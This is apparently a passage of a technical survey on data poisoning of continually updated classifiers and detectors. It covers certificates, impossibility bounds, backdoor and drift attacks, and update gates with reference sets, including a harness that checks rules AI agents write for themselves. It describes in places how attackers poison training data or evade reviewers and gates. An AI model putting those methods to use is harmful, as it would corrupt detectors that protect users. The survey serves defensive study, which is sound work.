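| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Theorem 1 allows ℓ to be any measure of harm, so a defender could avoid this problem by calculating one certificate for the average loss on attacks alone and another for the average loss on legitimate inputs alone. Each certificate covers every permitted attacker, so both would hold at once and would limit the long-run miss rate and the long-run false-alarm rate.

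In their image experiments, Bose and colleagues measured harm on the same mixture of data that the classifier normally received. If the two classes in a pair are equally common, a limit on overall error also limits the error on either class to twice that figure. This does not hold for a fraud detector, because its classes are not equally common. A separate certificate for attacks would need a representative sample of them, and it would not cover new kinds. If its upper limit on the hinge loss were 1 or more, it would not rule out the detector missing every attack.

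Some certificates apply to individual predictions, which suits threat recognition better. With Wang and Feizi's method, an operator could test the monthly models on known phishing messages and measure the share they flag by a majority too large for an attack of limited length to overturn. That share would be a certified level of threat recognition against such attacks. The operator could do the same with legitimate mail to certify a limit on false alarms.

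Certificates for individual predictions can be hard to calculate exactly. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers how much of the training data an attacker would have to change to alter one prediction, such as the decision on the attacker's own loan application. Even for linear classifiers, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast on large data sets. The paper therefore calculates a lower and an upper limit on the answer, and a defender can rely on the lower limit.

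### Bad days within a good average

Even a certificate for attacks alone would not meet the retention requirement, because it would limit only the average miss rate and the requirement applies at every moment. A limit on the average still restricts how often the miss rate can be high. If the long-run average is at most 1%, the miss rate can be 50% or higher for no more than 2% of the time, or about seven days a year. A defender could also define the harm as 1 whenever the miss rate exceeds the permitted limit and 0 otherwise. Theorem 1 would then limit how often the detector fails the requirement. Bose and colleagues did not calculate such a certificate, and their method for linear classifiers relies on the hinge loss, which is smoother than this measure of harm.

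A long-run average also doesn't reflect the effect of a bad start. Suppose an attacker poisons the initial data so that the running average starts 10 units from the true mean, and η is 0.01. If the attacker then supplies 5% of the inputs at distance 10, the average displacement over the first 1,000 inputs is about 1.45, nearly three times the long-run limit of 0.5.

### From linear models to neural networks

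Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies them with a different method, which calculates limits on the weights that poisoned training could produce. The fastest version keeps a lowest and highest possible value for each weight. At every training step, it calculates how far an attacker could push each weight in either direction by altering up to n examples in the batch, and widens the range accordingly. After training, a prediction is certified if it stays the same for every combination of weights within the ranges.

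This method assumes fixed starting weights, training settings and data order. Under those assumptions, the ranges cover an attacker who watches each step, because they allow for the worst possible change at every step. A defender can also apply the method separately to attacks and legitimate inputs, and include triggers that the attacker adds later.

The main difficulty is that the ranges may become too wide to be useful. Sosnin and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier that had ten weights and 128 training examples, one of which could have the wrong label. The fast version took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. Calculating each weight's range exactly reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

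A more realistic test used a network that had already learned to distinguish normal from abnormal eye scans, and trained only its final layer on a new kind of abnormality. The attacker had to mislabel at least 600 scans in each batch of 6,000 before the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this extra training. Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even without poisoning, allowing very small changes to the scans at test time brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

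For handwritten digits, the method produced certificates within seconds. A competing method, which divides the data among 3,000 models and combines their predictions by vote, took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every test.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) applies mixed-integer programming to exact certification. This is the technique used in the 54-minute calculation for the ten-weight classifier, and that running time suggests that exact certificates will be hard to obtain for large networks.

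These certificates suit a training run with a definite end. Sosnin and colleagues found that larger networks weakened the guarantees, and that useful ones often required large batches or few passes through the data. A detector that updates every night has no final training step, so the possible range of each weight could keep growing until the certificate guarantees nothing. Bose and colleagues' limit doesn't weaken with time, but they have calculated it only for averages and linear classifiers.

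## When is a guarantee impossible, and what restores it?

Some guarantees are impossible for any update rule, because an attacker can produce exactly the data that honest change would produce. Suppose a company's mail filter starts to receive invoices that link to an unfamiliar payment page. They could come from a supplier that has changed its billing system, or from a fraudster who sends identical messages and deceives the recipients. In both cases, the recipients pay and nobody reports the messages as spam.

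The filter receives the same messages and labels in both worlds, so it learns the same model. If that model accepts the invoices, it misses every one of these attacks in the attack world. If it flags them, it blocks a real supplier in the honest world. Accepting a random share q of the invoices doesn't help either, because the miss rate on them is then q in the attack world and the false-alarm rate is 1 − q in the honest world. These rates add up to 1, as they do for a filter that flags mail without reading it. More data doesn't help as long as the fraudster keeps up the imitation.

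### Three premises and how to remove them

The argument assumes that the filter has no information from outside the stream, that it must adapt to honest change, and that the attacker can imitate such change. A guarantee may become possible if any of these assumptions is false.

Outside information could be a phone call to the supplier, or the later discovery that the payments went to a thief. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, show that a little of it may be enough. If half of the data are fake and look like the real half moved some distance away, no learner can tell which half is real. But a learner can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, and use a few verified examples to choose between them. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The final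 answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate, so *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) looks for more accurate lists. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a practical test for poison that uses some clean data, but the minimum amount needed is still unknown.

Imitation is harder when the attacker controls little of the data, cannot influence labels, or has to obey physical constraints, as in the water-treatment plant, but it can be easy elsewhere. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then tended to see a cat in any picture with a hat. Some real cats might wear hats, so nothing in the data marks the hat as a backdoor. They also found that adding a small tennis ball to a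 picture could make an unpoisoned classifier label it "tennis ball". They conclude that every defence against backdoors must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

An attacker can also time an attack to look like honest change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject a false change while the data are stable, so that the learner adapts to a change that never happened. Others attack during a real change to slow or cancel the learner's adaptation.

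Freezing the filter removes the need to adapt, with the drawbacks described earlier. A milder option is to assume that honest change is slow. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) reports that a learner can keep its error near ε if the correct answer changes for no more than about ε²/d of inputs per step, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. If d is 10 and the permitted error is 10%, the correct answers can change for roughly 0.1% of inputs per step, ignoring a constant factor. Halving the permitted error requires the drift to be four times slower.

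Labelling errors make drift harder to follow. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives the first guarantees for drift combined with Massart noise, in which each label is wrong with a probability that can vary between inputs but stays below a fixed limit. Part of the error grows with the cube root of the speed of drift, and the paper gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid this. The attacker in the invoice example is stronger than Massart noise because they can also choose which messages to send. If honest data changes at a limited speed, a filter can reject sudden changes, but a patient attacker can stay below the limit, as in the boiling-frog attack.

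### How small a share is enough

The invoice example doesn't show how much data an attacker needs. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, answered this for a learner that trains on a single pool of labelled examples. Each example is malicious with a fixed probability ν, the attacker's share. The attacker chooses both the content and the label of malicious examples, knows the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner has to keep its error on honest data below ε, whatever the honest data look like. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this once

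ν ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof that needs only two kinds of message. Suppose the permitted error is 10%. Of 1,000 honest messages, 900 are letters that are certainly harmless and 100 are the new invoices. The attacker adds 100 more invoices with the wrong label, which is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%, of all messages. If the invoices are harmless, the honest copies are labelled "legitimate" and the attacker's copies "spam"; if they are fraudulent, the labels are reversed. The filter receives the same data in both cases: 900 harmless letters, 100 invoices labelled "legitimate" and 100 labelled "spam". If it chooses the wrong label for invoices, it misclassifies 10% of honest mail. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

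An attacker who controls a share ν of the data makes it impossible to guarantee an error below ν/(1 − ν). That limit is 1.01% for a 1% share, 5.3% for 5% and 25% for 20%. The same ratio limited how far, in radii, an attacker could move the centroid detector.

The proof works with a non-adaptive attacker, who sends the same mislabelled invoice every time without using what they know about the model. Keeping the model secret would therefore not restore the guarantee.

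When attacks are rare, an attacker who controls a very small share of the training examples can make a filter miss them all. Suppose 100 of 10,000 honest examples are attacks, all of one kind, and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled as legitimate. These copies make up 0.99% of the total, but the filter now sees that kind of example labelled each way equally often, and if it guesses wrong, it misses every attack. Kearns and Li's original proof, which treats misses and false alarms separately, shows that if the attacker controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples offered as attacks and the same share of those offered as legitimate, no learner can guarantee that both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay below ε.

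These limits apply to worst-case honest data, and a particular data set can be much easier. The certificate for handwritten digits in the previous section guaranteed an error of at most 7%, while the general limit for that amount of poison is 30%. The two figures are consistent because the certificate covered one known data set and an idealised outlier filter.

Kearns and Li also found that learning becomes possible again when the attacker's share of the examples is below ε/4, where ε is the permitted error. If the correct rule is one of a finite set, the learner can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Given enough data, this works with up to 2.5% malicious examples for a permitted error of 10%, but the rule may take impractically long to compute.

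### Which messages the attacker can choose

Random labelling errors are far easier to tolerate than malicious examples. If 9.1% of all labels are flipped at random, about 91 of the 100 honest invoices keep their correct label, and the filter can follow the majority. With enough data, some learners can tolerate any rate of random flips below 50%. Diochnos shows that learning takes no more data if an attacker decides whether to flip each label, as long as the examples are still picked at random.

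The attacker's advantage therefore comes from concentrating wrong labels on one rare kind of message. A company could reduce this advantage by asking randomly chosen recipients to label randomly chosen messages, instead of counting voluntary reports. An attacker with 5% of the accounts would then supply about 5% of the labels for each kind of message.

An attacker is stronger if it can see the whole data set before deciding which examples to alter. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Bshouty and others that, against such an attacker, no learner has more than an even chance of getting its error below 2ν.

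An attacker who cares about only one future message can do even more damage. Suppose recipients disagree about a certain newsletter, and half of them consider it spam. The filter has 10,000 votes and follows the majority. By chance, the count usually falls within 100 votes of an even split. An attacker who knows how the next recipient would label the newsletter can therefore almost always make the majority disagree with that recipient by changing 100 votes, or 1%. The filter is then wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack. If the filter instead chose its answer at random, in proportion to the votes, the same attack would make it wrong only about 51% of the time.

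*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves a general version of this. When no available rule fits the honest data perfectly, a learner that uses no randomness can be wrong almost every time on the targeted message. Suitable randomized learners limit the extra error to about √(dν), where ν is the attacker's share of the data, even if the attacker sees their random numbers in advance. When some rule fits perfectly, the limit is about dν and the learner needs no randomness. With d at 10 and ν at 0.1%, the two limits are about 10% and 1%, ignoring constant factors.

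A learner can also avoid Kearns and Li's limit if it knows where each example came from. Suppose ten branch offices supply equal amounts of training mail and an attacker controls the mail from three of them. If the company pools the mail, it can't guarantee an error below 43%, because the attacker controls 30% of the examples. But Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if the company records which office supplied each message, the error can approach the best possible as each office supplies more mail. This works whenever the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. Honest collections resemble one another more closely as they grow, so a corrupted collection must either differ noticeably from them or do little harm.

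The proof assumes that the honest offices all receive the same kind of mail. It also requires more mail from each office, since adding offices with little mail each does not have the same effect. Above all, the attacker must be confined to certain sources. A spammer who writes to all ten offices corrupts every source, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Poisoning a sequence of tasks

Kearns and Li's learner trains once. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hu and Duan look for similar limits when a model trains on a sequence of T tasks. Like EWC, their learner pays a penalty for moving away from its previous weights when it trains on a new task. The attacker knows the current model and data and can alter the data of some tasks. Hu and Duan classify attacks along three dimensions:

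- **Frequency** depends on K, the number of poisoned tasks. An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, for example if the attacker poisons one task in ten indefinitely. It is infrequent if K stays below a fixed number, however long the learning continues.
- **Size** depends on M, the limit on the average squared size of the changes to a task's data. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
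- **Pattern** depends on the average of the changes. An attack is shifted if the average is not zero, so that the changes push the data in some direction. It is non-shifted if the changes are noise that averages to zero.

They then ask whether the model converges, meaning its error falls towards that of the best possible model as the number of tasks grows.

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
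|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence, with a check between consecutive tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, with specially chosen penalties |

Theorem 3.1 covers the cases without a guarantee. Its proof uses a model that learns a single number. Suppose that the true number is 5 and that each task supplies one noisy measurement y of it. The model's estimate w moves part of the way towards each measurement:

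w(t) = c(t) × w(t − 1) + (1 − c(t)) × (y(t) + attack(t))

The penalty determines c(t), which lies between 0 and 1. If the true number is 5 and the attacker adds 1 to every measurement, a model that updates enough to lose its initial error will settle, on average, at 6. A model that updates too little to reach 6 keeps some of its initial error, so it would fail even without an attack. As in the invoice problem, the model would receive the same measurements, averaging 6, if the true number were 6 and nobody were attacking.

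The proof for unbounded noise uses the same model. After T tasks, the estimate is essentially a weighted average of T measurements. If the attacker adds independent noise with variance M to each measurement, the variance of the average is at least M/T. With 100 tasks, this minimum is 0.01 when M is 1 and 1 when M is 100. If M grows in proportion to T, the error never disappears.

Failing to converge to the truth may still be fairly harmless. If the attacker adds 0.01 to each measurement instead of 1, the model settles only 0.01 from the truth. In both proofs, the attacker also poisons every task. If they added 1 to only one measurement in ten, a model that gave all tasks equal weight would settle at about 5.1, which is 0.1 from the truth.

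The theorem is about overall error, so it doesn't directly measure how many attacks a detector would miss. Suppose the model is learning the score above which a filter flags a message. Raising that threshold from 5 to 6 lets through an attack that scores 5.5 but not one that scores 9. If every attack scores 9, the filter still catches them all even though the model fails to converge.

The theorem covers only learners that penalise changes to their weights, and Hu and Duan leave replay-based learners to future work. But the constant shift in their example would defeat any learner that sees only the poisoned measurements, because the honest and attacked worlds produce identical data. Replay would help only if some stored examples were clean. The theorem also doesn't apply to learners with trusted data. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 trusted measurements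 is typically within about 0.2 of the truth, which would be enough to reveal a shift of 1.

### A check between consecutive tasks

When the attacker can poison only a few tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. A large change in the weights suggests that the current task is malicious, but an honest task can also cause one by correcting the effect of earlier poison.

Hu and Duan resolve this with a score that combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. In the one-number example, the score is the difference between the two latest measurements. Suppose earlier poison has left the estimate at 9 and each update moves it halfway to the new measurement. Two honest measurements of 5 move it to 7 and then to 6. These updates are large, but the score is 0. If the next measurement is a poisoned 15, the estimate jumps to 10.5 and the score is 10.

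A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks is malicious, so the algorithm discards both and restores the model it had before them. Ten isolated attacks would therefore make the learner discard up to 20 tasks, ten of them honest. In the one-number example, two consecutive measurements with the same large shift produce a score of 0, so the check has to detect the attack when it begins or ends.

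With a suitable threshold and penalty, the final error is at most of the order of

K²/(εT)

In this formula, ε is the allowed probability that the check ever flags an honest task, not the error limit in Kearns and Li's theorem. The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the model undetected. The threshold must be high enough that ordinary noise rarely crosses it in T tasks, so an undetected attack can shift one task by about √(T/ε). That task has a weight of about 1/T in the final model, so it moves the model by about 1/√(εT). K such tasks together move it by about K/√(εT), and squaring this gives the error.

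Doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore quadruples the limit, and learning from ten times as many tasks with the same number poisoned reduces it to a tenth. Lowering the permitted false-alarm probability from 5% to 1% makes the limit five times as high, because a more tolerant check lets larger attacks through. If the attacker can poison 1% of all tasks, K²/T is 1 after 10,000 tasks and 10 after 100,000, so the limit gets worse with time. When ordinary noise rarely takes extreme values, Hu and Duan can lower the threshold and let K grow with T, but more slowly.

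The proof applies to linear models trained with squared error. It assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that the tasks contain enough information about every dimension of the data. It also assumes that all the tasks share the same true weights, so the learner never has to adapt to honest change. In practice, a sudden honest change, such as a supplier's new invoices, could raise the score as much as an attack would, and the algorithm would discard the honest data.

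### Noise in every task

If the attacker poisons most tasks, discarding them would leave little to learn from. But when the attacks are bounded and don't shift the data, the errors they cause tend to cancel out over time. In the one-number example, the attack adds M/T to the variance of a plain average of the measurements, and this added variance disappears as T grows if M stays fixed.

An attacker can still slow the learning by concentrating the noise where the model is most sensitive. With EWC's usual penalty, the damage depends on the single direction in which the data provide the least information about the correct weights. Hu and Duan treat the choice of penalties as a game in which the defender minimises the error under the attacker's best response. The resulting penalties reduce the model's sensitivity in the most vulnerable directions until the attacker gains nothing by choosing one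 of them over another.

The improvement is proved for a special case in which the set of vulnerable directions stays the same over time. Under both methods, the part of the error caused by the attack shrinks in proportion to 1/T as tasks accumulate. The new penalties make this part smaller but don't change that rate.

### Tests on 100 tasks

Hu and Duan tested both defences on small photographs, divided into 100 tasks of 500 images each. For the test of infrequent attacks, they poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. On CIFAR-100, a fixed network trained beforehand turned each image into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier kept learning. In the poisoned tasks, the attacker added 10 to each of these numbers. In the other test, they trained a whole network from scratch on CIFAR-10.

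The check identified all ten attacks in both tests. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of an unattacked model. EWC without the check and iCaRL, which replays stored examples, both learned more slowly under attack. iCaRL was the better of the two because replaying clean examples repeatedly moved the model back towards what it had learned before.

The score rose sharply during each attack on CIFAR-100 while accuracy stayed fairly stable, so an operator who watched only accuracy might not have noticed the attacks. However, adding the same amount to every number is a conspicuous attack, and the attacker did not try to evade the check. The researchers also used a simpler threshold than the one in the proof, flagging any score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five. An attacker who increased the poison slowly might raise that average too and avoid being flagged.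 The attack on CIFAR-100 altered the inputs, whereas the proof covers only altered labels, so the test suggests that the method works more widely but does not confirm the guarantee.

When the attacker could add bounded, non-shifted noise to every CIFAR-100 task, the ranking reversed, and iCaRL did much worse than EWC and the other methods that penalise changes to the weights. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL's lack of a penalty, which leaves it more sensitive to noise aimed at vulnerable directions. Another possible reason is that when every task is poisoned, the examples iCaRL stores may be poisoned too. With the specially chosen penalties, the model learned faster and lost less accuracy than with standard EWC. A defender who expects a few large attacks therefore has reason to store clean examples, while one who expects constant small disturbances has more reason to limit how far each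 task can move the weights.

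## Which checks keep an updating detector reliable?

The simplest protection is never to update. A frozen detector learns nothing from an attacker, but it falls behind as attacks change. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, measured how far 30 Windows malware detectors fell behind. They trained every detector on the same files, none newer than 2017, and then tested them, without updates, on 125,921 files dated January 2019 to April 2022. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for four of the detectors that did best at release.

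| Frozen detector | Files from the training period | Files from 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT, decision trees that use features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDnn, likewise | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv, likewise | 0.99 | 0.52 |

EMBER GBDT and MalConv looked equally good at release, so a test at that point doesn't show how well a detector will age. The best detectors' scores rose and fell from one four-month period to the next instead of declining steadily. The later files came from a different collection, and malware authors can fake a file's date, so age may not explain the whole loss.

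A change of data source can reduce detection as much as the passage of time. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a frozen detector that held its detection rate for nine months. It caught 92% of malware in the month when a rival detector fell to 84%, but only 55% on a different collection from a period not covered by its underlying models' training data. The training data did cover the nine months, which may have inflated the first result.

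Attackers also make a frozen detector go out of date faster. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services and revise it until nothing flags it. A frozen detector stays the same while they do this. Ponte and colleagues tested detectors on disguised malware, with up to 500 attempts per file. On a robustness scale where 1 means catching every disguised file, EMBER GBDT scored 0.80 and MalConv scored 0.18. Freezing stops all poisoning after release but does not stop evasion, and it relies on clean training data and a stored model that nobody can alter.

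### Letting only part of the system learn

A company can combine a core detector that never updates with a layer that learns, and flag a message whenever either one flags it. An attacker who poisons the learning layer then cannot make the filter miss an attack that the core recognises. If the core catches 95% of known phishing, the combined filter catches at least 95% of it. But an attacker can still poison the layer into blocking legitimate mail, and the filter's false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two parts' rates. The layer also cannot correct the core's false alarms.

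An operator can limit updates to the alarm threshold, which is all that *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* recommends refitting for a new source of files. An attacker can still shift the threshold by getting malware into the sample used to set it. Suppose the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of a sample of files believed to be legitimate, but 2% of the sample is malware that scores higher than everything else. Every flagged file is then malware, and the other half of the malware falls below the new threshold.

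Delaying updates gives people time to correct wrong labels. If the company trains its filter only on mail that is at least 30 days old, someone may have reported a fake invoice by then, and the filter learns from the corrected label. But the filter must then classify new campaigns using training data that is at least a month old, and the delay doesn't help against fraud that nobody discovers. Updating in batches lets engineers inspect the data before the detector learns from it, and limits how far one night's traffic can move a centroid detector.

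Human review protects the labels. *Trident* describes periodic expert labelling and retraining as the main answer to changing malware, and says it is effective but slow and expensive. Computing is a smaller obstacle, at least for EMBER GBDT, which Ponte and colleagues could retrain in four minutes after extracting the features. Reviewers usually see only selected cases, to save effort. *DRMD* (2025), for example, describes a single system that classifies files, refers some to experts and declines to decide on others.

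Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested how well analyst review of unusual files protects against a backdoor in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their simulation, 6,212 files arrived in a month, and analysts examined the 500 that differed most from the training data. Every file that entered training had a correct label. The attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which entered training labeled as harmless, and later added the same trigger to malware. With 100 such programs, the retrained classifier classified 87% to 100% of the malware carrying the trigger as harmless.

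The same alterations had already fooled the unpoisoned classifier 96 to 100% of the time, so the poisoning added nothing at that size, and the result doesn't show that human review failed. On a collection of Android apps, where the attacker could change at most 50 features, 4,000 poisoned apps raised the attack's success rate from about 72% to 87%.

The attacker also had to keep the marked malware out of the analysts' 500 files, and more poison sometimes made this harder. The network that picked out unusual files had to tell the poisoned programs apart. It ran out of room near the centre of the harmless class and moved marked files away from it. In one test, the marked files' average distance from that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. A larger network did not show this effect on the same data, so a defender can't count on it.

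Correct labels are enough to stop poisoning in some problems but not in others. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier whose attacker chooses the inputs but not their labels. The attacker needs only a small number of inputs if correctly labelled inputs of every size up to some limit push the classifier straight towards the attacker's goal. If all correctly labelled inputs lie in a region that excludes this direction, the attacker cannot reach the goal, however many inputs it sends. Other problems fall between these two cases.

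Review therefore stops poisoning that depends on wrong labels, as long as the reviewers are honest and competent and the attacker cannot control what they see. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, by Korycki and Krawczyk, describes an attack on reviewers that takes less effort: sending inputs that look new and informative. Even if the experts recognise every input as malicious, checking them takes up their time.

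### Testing each update before release

A trusted reference set is a protected collection of known attacks and legitimate cases that the detector never trains on. An operator can use it as a gate:

1. Save the current version of the detector.
2. Train a candidate on the new data, away from live traffic.
3. Run the candidate on the reference attacks to count misses, and on the legitimate cases to count false alarms.
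4. Accept the candidate if both counts are within their limits. If it catches a new attack but also blocks legitimate cases, narrow it and test it again. Otherwise discard it.
5. After release, keep testing it on newly verified cases, and restore a saved version if it fails.

Engineers can narrow a candidate classifier by retraining it with more legitimate examples that resemble the attack. A written rule needs an exception instead, as in the broadness check from *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*.

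Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate that checks the rules AI agents write for themselves after a failure. The gate replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two protected sessions in which something worked. It accepts a rule only if the score on the failure improves by at least 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale and no measured score falls by that much.

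Over 16 runs on office, command-line and customer-service tasks, the gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure they were written for but damaged something else. An operator who checked only whether the latest attack now fails would have accepted all 211. Some of the damage may have been due to chance, because agents' behavior varies from run to run and the researchers did not measure how often a second replay would produce the same result.

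The gate sits outside the agent, which cannot edit the evaluator, the stored sessions or the record of accepted rules. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent does not try to get around the gate. They also acknowledge that the gate cannot detect damage to behaviour that no stored session tests.

### What 3,000 clean results prove

The size of the reference set determines how much a perfect score means. If a detector's true miss rate is p, its chance of catching n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 attacks, this chance falls to 5% when

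(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

An operator who sees no misses in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. The upper limits for smaller and larger sets are:

| Independent attacks tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 legitimate test cases, it could still raise up to ten a day at a company that receives 10,000 legitimate messages daily.

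Independence is hard to achieve. If the 3,000 phishing messages are variations on ten campaigns, and the detector tends to catch or miss a whole campaign at once, the test is closer to ten cases than to 3,000. Zero misses in ten cases is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

The limit also covers only attacks like those in the set. A backdoored candidate can pass with a perfect score because none of the reference attacks carries the trigger. A focused attack on a message that has not yet arrived can also pass because the set does not contain that message, which is also why the RONI defence failed to catch such attacks. The gate works best against poison that makes a detector forget or accept a known kind of attack, or block common kinds of legitimate input.

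New attacks have to be added to the reference set as they appear. *DRMD* lists conditions for a fair test of a detector over time, which also suit a reference set: all the training examples must be older than the test examples, the test examples must come from the same period, and the proportion of attacks must be realistic. If a set mixes years, a detector's success on many old attacks can hide its failure on recent ones.

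### Small losses that add up

If the gate allows each update to raise the miss rate by up to 0.1 percentage points over the previous version, fifty updates can all pass and together raise it by five points.

Medical regulators face this problem with software that learns. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only "locked" algorithms and required a new review for later changes. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed that a manufacturer state in advance what it expects to change and how it will check each change. Once the FDA approved this protocol, the manufacturer could release updates without further review. The proposal did not specify the checks, so Feng and colleagues compared several. They assumed that the manufacturer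 could submit any update, even a harmful one, which makes their results relevant to poisoning.

In one simulation, updates alternated between lowering the share of sick patients detected and lowering the share of healthy patients cleared. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25. The gate compared each update with the previous version and allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved, so each update looked acceptable. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and by the end both were significantly worse than at the start. Given enough data, a gate that compared updates with the original version would have rejected the second update, which was already worse on both measures.

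Comparing updates only with the original version can also let performance decline. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The gate that used only the original had the worst results because it accepted almost anything better than the starting point, including updates much worse than the current version. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by comparing each update with every version approved so far, without greatly reducing the number of good updates that passed.

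The guarantee assumes that patients do not change over time. The equivalent assumption is unrealistic for spam or malware, but an operator can get closer to it by comparing versions of the detector on old reference cases, whose correct answers rarely change, and judging performance on new attacks separately.

Slow poisoning also complicates rollback. If the attack began three months ago, last night's saved version is already partly poisoned, so the operator needs one from before the attack. Restoring it discards everything the detector learned from legitimate data in those three months, and the detector has to relearn it from checked data.

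### Reuse and leaks

Each use of a gate gives a bad update another chance to pass. A candidate with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through the 3,000-case test without a miss. If poisoning produces a different candidate with that miss rate every night, the chance that at least one passes within 20 nights is about 64%.

In *PACE* (2026), AI agents that adopted every apparent improvement changed themselves 13 to 21 times per run on average, and between 72% and 100% of these changes were not real improvements. The weakest agent lost about five points of accuracy. With a proper statistical test, the agents made fewer than one change per run. There was no attacker, so random variation alone caused the false improvements.

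One solution is to fix the total risk in advance and divide it among the tests. *SGM* (2025) proposed such a risk budget for systems that repeatedly modify themselves. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new test a smaller share of the budget and keeps the current version when a test is inconclusive. Dividing a total risk of 5% equally over a year of nightly updates allows about 0.014% per update. The filter then has to catch about 8,900 reference attacks without a miss, instead of 3,000.

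A system that runs indefinitely eventually has almost no budget left and stops accepting even good updates. Feng and colleagues avoid this by returning each share to the budget later. In their simulations, they aimed to keep the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any stretch of about 15 updates. For a filter updated nightly, that limit would allow up to about five bad updates a year on average.

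Dividing the risk does not help if someone uses earlier test results to design later candidates, so Feng and colleagues test only on newly collected data. An attacker who learns which cases are in the reference set could choose poison that changes the detector's decisions on similar cases but not on those in the set. Even without seeing the set, an attacker with a test account can find out which updates passed. The operator should keep the cases secret and replace some of them regularly, but each replacement needs a label from a source the attacker cannot influence. If the operator refreshes the set automatically from recent traffic, the attacker can choose some of the test cases.

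### Telling honest change from poisoning

A drift detector monitors a stream of data for change. Many track a model's errors or compare recent data with older data. At the first warning, the system starts collecting recent examples. If the change continues, it replaces the old model with one trained on those examples. An attacker who can trigger the alarm can therefore get the model replaced by one trained on their data.

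Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector to resist data poisoning. A small neural network learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels, and the system signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors no longer helps predict the next batch. The detector limits the influence of poisoned data by reducing the effect of extreme examples on training and switching off inputs that look like noise.

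They compared the new detector with five standard ones on 12 streams of at least a million examples each, including network intrusions and attacks by hijacked household devices. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. In the other, they inserted between 10 and 100 false "concepts", each a group of 250 artificial examples consistent with one another. The new detector did best on every stream in both sets of tests. With the standard detectors, the classifier did worse than random guessing under the heaviest concept attacks.

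The false concepts made up at most about 2.5% of a stream, yet they did more damage than the wrong labels. Consistent poisoned data looks like a real change, while random errors partly cancel out.

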